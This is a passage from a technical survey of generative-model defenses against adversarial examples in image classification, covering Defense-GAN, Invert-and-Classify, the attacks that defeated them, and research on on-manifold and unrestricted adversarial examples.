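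At the standard setting of 200 steps and ten starts, the search took 0.675 seconds per image, or almost two hours for the 10,000 MNIST test images. Samangouei and colleagues considered such times acceptable for most applications. *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) reports 442 seconds for 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images at the same setting. In that test, doubling the number of starts doubled the time, just as doubling the steps did, perhaps because the graphics card was already fully occupied. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by a team that included two of Defense-GAN's designers, calls the search "extremely slow in practice". Later versions replaced or shortened it with a trained encoder.

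### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

The search also provides a detector without extra computation. Like MagNet's first kind of detector, it flags an input as attacked if the reconstruction error, ‖G(z*) − x‖₂², exceeds a threshold. Samangouei and colleagues reported the detector's performance separately. Unlike Meng and Chen, they did not count rejections as correct answers, so their accuracy figures are the fraction of inputs classified correctly.

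Detection improved with more steps and especially with more random starts. A search that gets stuck on a clean image leaves a large error, which looks like an attack. Very small perturbations were hard to detect without also flagging many clean images.

Lin and colleagues report how well attacks can be detected from Defense-GAN's reconstructions, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The area for FGSM was 0.99 on MNIST and 0.65 on CIFAR-10, and for the Carlini-Wagner attack it was 0.97 and 0.68. The FGSM figures aren't directly comparable, because the perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

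### The loop as protection

Samangouei and colleagues gave the search a second role, as an obstacle to attackers. The generator and classifier together form an ordinary network that an attacker can easily differentiate. But the code z* depends on the input through L steps of gradient descent, and the attacker has to differentiate those too. For one random start, applying the chain rule to a single step gives

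dzₗ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₗ) · dzₗ/dx + 2ηJₗᵀ

where Jₗ is the matrix of the generator's derivatives at zₗ and Hₗ holds the second derivatives of the error with respect to the code. The attacker starts from dz₀/dx = 0, since the starting code doesn't depend on the input, and applies the formula L times. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this becomes prohibitive when L is large.

The Defense-GAN paper concluded that more search steps make the defense more robust to gradient attacks, because classifier A's MNIST accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. Poor reconstruction at 25 steps could explain the difference just as well, since another classifier's accuracy on clean digits rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range.

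Other results also suggest that the white-box attack wasn't working. On Fashion-MNIST, classifier A with Defense-GAN had 87.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but 58.6% or 47.9% under black-box FGSM at the same budget, depending on the substitute model. Without the defense, the white-box attack was much stronger than the black-box one, as expected. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Samangouei and colleagues also found that giving the attacker the random starting codes made little difference, although an attack that actually followed the search should benefit from knowing them.

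Lin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the original tests of Defense-GAN and PixelDefend had either not considered end-to-end attacks or failed to make them work. The search loop could be overcome. Chen, Xie and Zhu, for example, later extracted the gradient by retracing the search's path backwards.

### Comparison with MagNet's encoder

MagNet also replaces an image with a reconstruction, but its encoder computes the code in a single pass, whereas Defense-GAN searches for it. Samangouei and colleagues considered this the most important difference between the two systems and expected the search to make Defense-GAN more robust, especially to white-box attacks.

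In Samangouei and colleagues' MNIST tests with classifier A, MagNet had 19.1% accuracy under white-box FGSM and 3.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second figure is below the undefended classifier's 14.1% and far below the 99.5% that Meng and Chen had reported. But Meng and Chen's attacker ignored the defense, their score counted rejections as successes, and they never claimed that MagNet could withstand an attacker who knew its parameters. Samangouei and colleagues also used a different autoencoder, which compresses an image into 128 numbers instead of the original's 588.

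An attacker can easily differentiate through MagNet's encoder, so the white-box comparison may mostly reflect how easy each system is to differentiate. The black-box results avoid this problem because the attacker uses no gradients from either defense. Defense-GAN still outperformed MagNet in those results, by 18 to 42 points on MNIST but only 3 to 19 points on Fashion-MNIST.

### Reruns and richer datasets

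Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, got much lower accuracy from the same method. They ran the search for 5,000 steps on adversarial images made without taking the purifier into account. Accuracy was 74% on MNIST and 43% on Fashion-MNIST under FGSM, and 12% and 11% under the basic iterative method. Their PGD attack, which is almost the same algorithm as the basic iterative method, left MNIST accuracy at 74%, so the 12% and 11% are probably due in large part to the attack's settings. They also trained their MNIST GAN for only 2,000 steps and did not tune it.

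Lin and colleagues tested a version of Defense-GAN against FGSM at a budget of 0.3, computed on the classifier alone, and measured 83% accuracy on MNIST and 34% on Fashion-MNIST. The original paper had reported 98.8% and 87.9% at the same budget, supposedly against an attacker who knew the whole system. A poor GAN doesn't explain the lower results, because Lin and colleagues' version had 98% accuracy on clean MNIST digits. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes, it had 96% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on Fashion-MNIST.

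Defense-GAN depends heavily on the quality of its generator, as its designers acknowledged. GANs are hard to train because the generator and discriminator have to improve at a similar pace. Even a balanced pair can suffer mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output, as Bauer and Bindschaedler note in *Generative Models for Security* (2021). If a generator never produces sandals, the search has to replace an image of a sandal with something else. On photographs of house numbers, Santhanam and Grnarova tracked a variant of the search that also uses the discriminator's score, and the classifier's accuracy on the purified images generally rose as the GAN trained, though unevenly.

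CIFAR-10 was too difficult for the GANs of the time. Samangouei and colleagues reported no results on it, and their published code supports only MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Defense-GAN lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 44%. Accuracy was 43% under FGSM and 44% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the purification itself caused almost all of the loss.

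Li and Ji ran the original Defense-GAN code on CIFAR-10 with three classifiers. Accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 51.9% under attacks they call white-box. In two black-box tests it was 20.2% and 11.7%, compared with 14.1% and 10.4% for the undefended classifiers. Their FGSM budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for this dataset, which makes these tests unusually harsh. But the reconstructions are also visibly poor, and *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) shows examples in which the object is no longer recognizable.

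A reconstruction can match an image closely in pixels and still be misclassified. Lin and colleagues compared five ways of reconstructing clean CIFAR-10 images with a generative model. Direct search over the latent code had the lowest mean squared error, 0.03, but a classifier correctly classified only 44% of its reconstructions. A trained encoder had a higher error, 0.10, but 59% of its reconstructions were classified correctly. The search minimizes only pixel error, so it may match the colors and background of a photograph while losing the object in it.

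## How Defense-GAN was attacked and what training against the attack achieved

Athalye and colleagues found that seven ICLR 2018 defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated Defense-GAN only partially and the other six fully. Samangouei and colleagues' own tests of Defense-GAN had shown one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Their Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on perturbation size, but it fooled the most vulnerable defended classifier on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%.

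Athalye and colleagues concluded that differentiating through Defense-GAN's search had made the gradients unusable, so they designed two attacks that don't differentiate through it. One tests what would happen if the search were perfect, and the other targets the search as it actually runs.

### Searching among the generator's own images

A perfect projector leaves any image that the generator can produce unchanged, because the nearest generated image to G(z) is G(z) itself. If an attacker finds a generated image that looks like x but fools the classifier, the projector will pass it straight through. Athalye and colleagues looked for such an image by solving

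minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. This is the Carlini-Wagner objective with G(z) in place of x + δ, so the attacker adjusts the latent code instead of the pixels. Athalye and colleagues started the attack from the code whose image best matches x, which they also found by gradient descent.

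They call this technique reparameterization. In general, the attacker needs a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The defended classifier's output on h(z) is then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), which no longer involves g. For a perfect projector, the generator G can serve as h.

The gradient of the objective with respect to the code is

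J(z)ᵀ · [ 2(G(z) − x) + c · ∇ℓ(G(z)) ]

where J(z) is the matrix of the generator's derivatives and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient passes through the generator only once. By contrast, an attacker who differentiates through Defense-GAN's search has to pass through the generator once for each of its 200 steps, which gives the gradient many chances to vanish or explode. With a single pass, 50,000 steps of the attack took less than a minute per image.

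Athalye and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a Wasserstein GAN and a classifier that had 99.3% clean accuracy. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the same classifier without a defense. These figures are L2 distances divided by the number of pixels, so the ordinary distances are about 2.1 and 1.45. Athalye and colleagues report a ratio of 1.46, presumably calculated from unrounded figures, since the rounded ones give 1.42.

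Even perfect projection would therefore have made the classifier only a little harder to fool. MagNet had increased the necessary distortion on MNIST by a similar amount, 37%, though against an attack with the harder task of producing a chosen wrong label. Some of the increase for Defense-GAN may not reflect robustness. A generator can't reproduce most digits exactly, so G(z) differs from x before the attack begins, and the measured distortion includes that difference.

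### Attacking the search as it runs

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Given the input G(z), a perfect search would return z with zero error. Defense-GAN's search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it ends at a different code, whose image resembles the input without matching it. The output is still a generated image, but not the one the attacker chose, although Athalye and colleagues describe the projection as moving the image off the generator's surface.

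A small shift is enough to spoil the attack. The attack minimizes distortion, so it tends to stop as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, and almost any movement may bring it back. The shift may also favor the defender, because gradient descent fits the faint details of an image last and the attacker's changes are likely to be among the faintest.

To attack the real system, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA as they had against PixelDefend, with Defense-GAN's search as the purifier. They penalized L2 distortion instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Each step requires a complete search, so 1,000 steps would take about 11 minutes at the 0.675 seconds per image that Samangouei and colleagues reported.

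The BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 55%. The largest distortion among the successful images was 0.0051, or an ordinary L2 distance of about 4.0. Athalye and colleagues report a 45% success rate in their main text, which agrees with 55% accuracy, but their appendix also mentions 50% success. They don't explain the difference, and the 50% may be a round number.

The identity function only roughly approximates a purifier that redraws the whole digit, so a better approximation might have lowered the 55%. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), purifiers based on generative models are particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks that compute gradients accurately.

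### Protection from an inexact search

In a note to their results, Athalye and colleagues say that the principle behind Defense-GAN has 0% accuracy, but that in practice imperfections make the theoretically optimal attack fail. These imperfections therefore make the system safer from that attack than it would be if it worked as intended.

A longer search improves accuracy on clean digits, but it also brings the system closer to the perfect projector, which the latent-code attack always defeats. A defender who switched to a faster optimizer or a better generator could weaken the defense without noticing, because performance on ordinary images would only improve.

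Search errors also don't stop an attacker who allows for them. Suppose the decision boundary is flat near an adversarial image, and the search adds a random error of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. Only the part of the error perpendicular to the boundary can change the classification, and its typical size is 1/√100 = 0.1. An attacker who goes 0.2 past the boundary would then succeed about 98% of the time. Errors that consistently undo the perturbation would be harder to overcome, but an attacker with a copy of the system can run the search, see what it does to an image, and adjust.

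### Invert-and-Classify

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) independently developed Invert-and-Classify (INC), a system very similar to Defense-GAN. INC uses the same kind of search to find a code z* whose image G(z*) is close to the input x. It rejects x as unnatural if the reconstruction error ‖G(z*) − x‖₂ is at least a threshold η, and otherwise classifies G(z*).

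For MNIST, the generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose decoder can also turn random codes into new images. Each code had 20 numbers. For CelebA, where the classifier again had to tell men from women, the generator came from a GAN with codes of 128 numbers.

In the first version of the paper, INC did well against attacks computed on the CelebA classifier alone. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 (about 6 out of 255, since pixel values ran from −1 to 1) reduced the bare classifier's accuracy from 97% to 1%, but accuracy with INC was 82%. Under three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, INC's accuracy was between 65% and 77%. Purification alone reduced accuracy on clean photographs to 84%.

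Ilyas and colleagues also tried to attack the complete system, but the search typically took more than 2,000 steps, and they could not make an attack through all of them work. They then trained a neural network to imitate the search and attacked that network together with the classifier. The resulting images fooled the imitation but usually not INC. Unlike BPDA, this attack used the imitation to produce the purified image as well as the gradient. The same approach also failed against PixelDefend.

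### The overpowered attack

Ilyas and colleagues next asked whether the classifier could be wrong even about images that the generator produces. Suppose INC accepts both a clean image x and an attacked version x′ that differs from it by at most ε. The search has matched each of them to within η, with codes z and z′. By the triangle inequality,

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

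If the attack changes INC's output, there must therefore be two generated images within 2η + ε of each other to which the classifier responds differently. The "overpowered" attack searches for such a pair directly:

maximize ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖₂² over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

Here C is the classifier's list of probabilities. The 2017 paper wrote the limit as η, and *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020) gives it explicitly as 2η + ε. To enforce the limit, the attack adds a penalty for pairs that are too far apart and adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs.

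The attacker is overpowered because it chooses both images, whereas an ordinary attacker has to start from a given photograph. The maximum also covers mistakes by the search itself, because if the search turns G(z) into a slightly different image G(z′), those two images are another pair within the limit. A small maximum would therefore guarantee that no attack within the budget could change INC's output much. But gradient descent may miss the worst pair, so the attack can reveal a weakness but can't prove that none exists.

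On CelebA, Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 steps and allowed the two images in each pair to differ by roughly two or three levels out of 255 per color value. Of the resulting pairs, 93% satisfied the limit, and the classifier labeled the two images differently in 57% of those. The average KL divergence between its two outputs was 2.47. Swapping probabilities of about 94% and 6% between two classes produces a divergence of about that size.

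As one moves gradually from a man's latent code to a woman's, the generated image changes continuously, but the classifier's label has to change at some point. Arbitrarily similar images on either side of that point will therefore get different labels. Many of the pairs did show faces with features of both sexes, and some were ambiguous even to people. Ilyas and colleagues objected mainly to the classifier's confidence, which was close to 0% or 100% even for these ambiguous faces and jumped after a tiny change. They define an adversarial example as a pair of inputs that a "reasonable person" would put in the same class but to which the classifier responds very differently.

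At this stage, none of the pairs produced different labels from the complete INC system. The search did not recover the codes z and z′ exactly, and its errors removed the disagreement. Ilyas and colleagues ran into the same obstacle as Athalye and colleagues, and wrote that they would not want to base security on such errors.

Their system for ImageNet nevertheless depended on stopping a search early. No good generator was available for such varied photographs, so they used a deep image prior, which starts with an untrained network, keeps its latent code fixed, and adjusts its weights until the output resembles the input. The network reproduces natural structure before fine noise, so stopping in time leaves out much of the perturbation. An attack on a ResNet alone, with a budget of about 6 out of 255, left it with 2% accuracy, or 40% when the deep image prior was applied to the attacked images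 first. The prior also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 71% to 52%. At twice the attack budget, the defenders had to stop after 100 steps instead of 500, because a longer search copied the perturbation, as with Defense-GAN. Stopping earlier reduced clean accuracy to 35%.

### Reducing Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%

The 2019 revision of the paper adapts the overpowered attack to Defense-GAN's inexact search. The attack adds random noise while it looks for an adversarial image and averages over that noise, so the image has to stay misclassified even when the search returns something slightly different. The same averaging works against defenses that use deliberate randomness.

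The adapted attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA. As Morlock and Wang explain, Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack with several noise settings and counted a digit as correct only if the classifier got it right under all of them. This scoring is reasonable, since an attacker can try several settings and use whichever works, and Athalye and colleagues also recommend reporting the best attack for each image. However, scoring this way gives a lower accuracy than any single setting would.

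Morlock and Wang ran the overpowered attack on Defense-VAE, a purifier that replaces Defense-GAN's search with a trained encoder, and found that the measured accuracy depended on the scoring. It was 33.5% when a digit counted as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly at every noise setting, and 44.4% when they pooled all the attacked images. Under six ordinary attacks, Defense-VAE's accuracy was between 96% and 98%. They also tested a version with an extra training loss that rewarded outputs the classifier labeled correctly. This version was more accurate under all six ordinary attacks, but its accuracy under the overpowered attack was only 27.3%.

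### When the digit itself changes

Morlock and Wang doubt that all these successful attacks should count as successes. Moving through the latent space changes the features that define a digit, so the attack can turn one digit into another. In one example they show, a person would no longer see the original class, although the L2 distance is only 3.82. In such cases the classifier's new label is correct, and counting it as an error makes the defense look worse than it is. They say there are many such examples, but they didn't count them.

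The distance in their example is close to 4.0, the largest distortion among the successful BPDA images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) shows why changes of this size are hard to interpret. If two images from different classes are no more than 2β apart, an attacker with an L2 budget of β can turn them into the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly. At a budget of 4.0, this affects digits up to 8 apart. When the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish attacked 3s from attacked 7s, training failed to converge at budgets above 3.8.

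This problem doesn't arise at smaller budgets. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) finds that the lowest possible error on the MNIST training images is zero for L2 budgets of 1.52 and 2.0. Its upper bound on that error rises sharply from a budget of about 3.0, but the bound also becomes looser there, so we can't tell from it how well the best classifier could do at 4.0.

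The true class of some of the digits used to compute the 3% figure may therefore have changed. This objection is weaker for Athalye and colleagues' latent-code attack, which fooled the classifier every time with images at an average distance of only about 2.1 from the originals.

### Training on the pairs

Ilyas and colleagues also used the overpowered attack to train a more robust classifier. Their method chooses the classifier's weights θ to solve

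minimize μ · max ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖₂² + (1 − μ) · (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, C(xᵢ))

where the maximum is over pairs of codes that satisfy the distance limit. The second part is the ordinary classification loss on N labeled images, and μ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The two parts check each other. A classifier that gave every image the same probabilities would make the first part zero, but would do badly on the second. At each training step, the attack takes 500 steps to find new pairs, and the classifier then learns to give the two images in each pair more similar outputs.

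This differs from adversarial training in pixel space, which changes a labeled image and trains the classifier to predict the original label. The generated pairs have no labels, so the loss only penalizes differing predictions within a pair. That reduces the harm when a change to an image also changes its class. If one image shows a 4 and the other a 9, the loss doesn't train the classifier to label the 9 as a 4, but it does push the classifier toward uncertainty about both.

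After this training, Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack again on the CelebA classifier. It found pairs with different labels in 22% of cases, down from 57%, and the average KL divergence fell from 2.47 to 0.08. Swapping probabilities of 60% and 40% gives a divergence of roughly 0.08. The label still changed at the decision boundary, but the classifier was much less confident there. Its accuracy on clean photographs, without purification, remained 97%.

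The 2019 version reports the following accuracies on CelebA, in percent. Budgets are L∞ limits on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Original classifier alone | Original classifier with INC | Retrained classifier with INC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Overpowered | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 1 | 82 | 86 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 0 | 80 | 77 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 0 | 70 | 84 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 0 | 62 | 75 |

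The overpowered attack, which had failed against the complete system in 2017, now reduced the accuracy of ordinary INC to 0%. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy under attack to 90%, the same as on clean photographs. It also recovered almost half of the clean accuracy lost by using INC, probably because a classifier whose output changes more gradually is less affected by imperfect reconstructions.

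The 90% figure comes from the kind of attack that the classifier had trained on, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would do against other adaptive attacks. The FGSM and PGD rows don't provide that evidence either. In 2017 Ilyas and colleagues computed their FGSM attacks on the unprotected classifier, and the figures for ordinary INC are the same in both versions. The PGD attacks were presumably oblivious to the defense too. Athalye and colleagues knew of the retrained system but did not test it.

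On MNIST, Ilyas and colleagues used only PGD to test their training, at L2 budgets of 1.5 and 2.5. Morlock and Wang describe the resulting classifier as strong against PGD, but that may overstate its robustness. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) developed an attack for the many networks that divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The attack computes the smallest successful perturbation within a region, then searches several hundred nearby regions, rather than following the gradient of a loss. They used it to show that PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack sometimes greatly overestimate robustness to L2 perturbations.

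The largest overestimates were for classifiers trained against L∞ perturbations and classifiers with provable guarantees. Croce and colleagues did not test the classifier trained on latent pairs, so its true accuracy could be close to the PGD figures or well below them. Provably guaranteed accuracy was still much lower several years later. The best certified MNIST classifier that *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* cites in 2023 had 73% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.52 and 56% at 2.0.

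Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their training also depends on a good generator. The pairs come only from images the generator can produce, so the training doesn't cover real images that it can't. The classifier may also overfit to artifacts in the generated images and learn to ignore flaws that real photographs don't contain.

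## Adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold

Perfect projection onto a generative model's manifold doesn't change an adversarial example that already lies on it, which is why Athalye and colleagues' latent-code attack would defeat an ideal Defense-GAN. If there are adversarial examples on the manifold of natural images close to ordinary images, even projection with a perfect model of natural images would fail to remove some attacks.

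### What "on the manifold" can mean

Researchers use "on-manifold adversarial example" in several senses. In the strict sense, the example lies on the true data manifold, so it could have occurred naturally in the dataset. Nobody can check this for photographs, so experiments in the strict sense use artificial data that follow a known rule. More often, the example lies on a model's approximation of the manifold, such as the set of images that a GAN can produce, and may have flaws that no real image has. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image that a classifier gets wrong and a person gets right, and it is not made by altering an original image.

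Moving along the manifold can change an image's true class, as in Morlock and Wang's example of a digit. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore put the true class into their definition. An altered image x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example for label y if

f(x̃) ≠ y and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

where p is the true probability of each label under the data distribution.

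### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a manifold that can be written down exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack was a version of PGD that rescales the point after each step to keep it on its sphere. It found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors all lie on the data manifold, so projection would not have changed them.

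The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction one picks as the pole. On a sphere of radius 1, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around one pole that covers 1% of the sphere. Height is approximately normally distributed, so the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error.

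Spreading the errors out differently doesn't help. By a known isoperimetric inequality, a cap is the shape that keeps errors farthest from the other points on average. From this Gilmer and colleagues derived a limit that applies to every classifier, which is approximately

d(E) ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

Here μ(E) is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, d(E) is the average distance to the nearest error, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The limit on this distance rises very slowly as the error rate falls. To double the limit from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1% to about one in 600,000, and at one in ten million the limit is still only 0.23.

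Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs. The measured distances were all close to the limit for each network's error rate, so the networks were about as robust as their test errors allowed. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for high-dimensional spheres, where nearly every point lies close to the boundary of any class that takes up enough of the sphere.

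The argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After 50 million training points, all 500 axes had acceptable lengths, and the network had no adversarial examples. After one million, well over half of the axes had the wrong length. The estimated error rate was still 10⁻¹¹ or lower, because the mistakes on different axes cancel at a random point, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the task almost perfectly, even under attack and with a modest amount of data. It works because two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost exactly r√2 apart, so typical distances on the two spheres differ.

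The spheres also differ from images in ways that matter for projection. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so there is only one direction off the manifold, whereas there are hundreds for MNIST digits. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors.

A sphere is also equally wide in every direction, while digits vary much more in some directions than in others. To see whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues imagined a set of errors at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network got 0.7% of the digits wrong, but its errors were on average only 1.3 away. A low error rate on MNIST therefore doesn't require errors to be that close, and something about the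 trained network must account for the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that sphere geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues wanted images whose manifold they knew, so they made a dataset called FONTS. It contains 28 × 28 images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each image randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A differentiable program draws every image from its letter, its typeface and six transformation values, which together serve as the latent code.

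They also used three existing datasets: EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. They approximated the manifolds of these datasets with VAE-GANs, which combine a variational autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator. They trained a separate one for each class, so that moving through its latent space should not change the class.

Their ordinary attack was a variant of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The on-manifold attack changes the latent code z instead of the pixels:

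maximize L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

where dec is the decoder and ζ is the change to the code. The two limits of 0.3 are in different units, so the attacks' success rates don't show which kind of image is closer to the original.

Stutz and colleagues first measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the manifold. On FONTS, they searched for the transformation values whose image came closest to each of 4,377 adversarial examples. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold about equaled the length of the perturbation. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat surface through it and 50 neighboring images, and got the same result. They concluded that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles.

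They explain this as a result of training. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold around a typical image. If the loss doesn't change along the manifold, its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold, so attacks that follow the gradient push the image off it.

Projection looks encouraging on FONTS, where it recovered the original image from almost every ordinary adversarial example. But the search fixed the letter and typeface at their true values, which a defender wouldn't know, and the attacks were designed without accounting for projection.

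Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, although these were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. The changes looked meaningful. For example, one removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, and the on-manifold attack's success rate fell along with the test error. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on new test images. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs' images were less like the classifier's real errors. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced the test error, especially when there were few training images, but this benefit shrank on datasets that were harder to model.

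By contrast, more data hardly changed how often ordinary attacks succeeded, even as the test error fell. Against fully connected networks, their success rate stayed close to 100%. Adversarial training made classifiers robust to ordinary attacks, but on FONTS it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same clean accuracy.

The results depend on a separate model for each class, which a purifier can't use because the input's class is unknown. When Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together, some attacks changed the true class, even when they reduced the limit on ζ to 0.1. Training on those images slightly increased the test error.

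### A classifier with almost unlimited data

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested the link between data and on-manifold errors on a much larger scale. Their task is to decide whether a curve in a 60 × 60 image crosses itself. One program draws each curve from a latent code, and another computes the correct label for any code. They could therefore check whether each on-manifold attack had changed the true label, whereas Stutz and colleagues could only try to prevent such changes.

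A ResNet trained on 66 million images classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. A PGD attack on the pixels, with an L2 budget of 0.15 that made the changes very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The most effective attack on the latent code reduced it only to 94.8%. That is about four times as many errors as without an attack, but the images the latent-code attack found tended to be difficult, with curves that almost cross or barely do. The pixel attack worked on both easy and difficult images.

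Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training images, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes small perturbations. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%. They don't expect this to keep working as images get larger. An image with four times as many pixels needs twice the L2 budget for the same change per pixel. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so training can require even more data.

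They argue from these results that PixelDefend and Defense-GAN failed because an accurate manifold is extremely difficult to learn in practice, not because the concept is wrong. The experiment supports the claim that most adversarial examples for this network were off the manifold. But it doesn't test a purifier, and few tasks have 66 million correctly labeled images. When trained on about 33,000 images, the same network classified only 89.35% of clean images correctly, so it made many more errors on the manifold.

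### Adversarial images with no original

An attacker who doesn't have to start from a particular photograph can search all realistic images for ones the classifier gets wrong. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) did this in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, using an AC-GAN, whose generator takes a class label y as well as a latent code z. Yang Song had also led the work on PixelDefend.

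Their attack starts from a random code z⁰ and adjusts it to lower the sum of three losses:

- The first falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label.
- The second penalizes codes that move too far from z⁰. Without it, the search might end at the same image every time.
- The third falls as a separate classifier, trained together with the GAN, becomes more confident in the intended label y. This is meant to keep the image recognizable.

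No distance guarantees an image's true label, so Song and colleagues had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label each image or reject it as not legitimate, and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

They attacked two certified classifiers, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. Each comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change its classification of certain images. They also attacked adversarially trained classifiers, including the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. All figures are percentages.

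| Classifier | Dataset | Success of attacks within a small budget | Success of unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | at most 35.0 | 86.6 |
| Certified, Kolter and Wong | MNIST | at most 5.8 | 88.8 |
| Adversarially trained, Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | CelebA | 20.5 | 91.1 |

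The last two columns measure different things. The small-budget figures give the share of real images that an attack can make the classifier mislabel. For the certified classifiers, Song and colleagues kept only generated images that the classifier had already mislabeled, and the success rate is the share of these that people assigned to the intended class. This rate was lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, and above 96% for the digit 8. The certificates cover only small changes to given images, so the high rates don't contradict them.

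The human check also shows that the images were not quite on the true manifold. Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a real one and asked people to pick out the artificial one. People succeeded 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, while guessing would give 50%. Ordinary PGD images, with perturbation budgets large enough to fool the classifiers about as often as these images did, were easier to spot, and people picked them out 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

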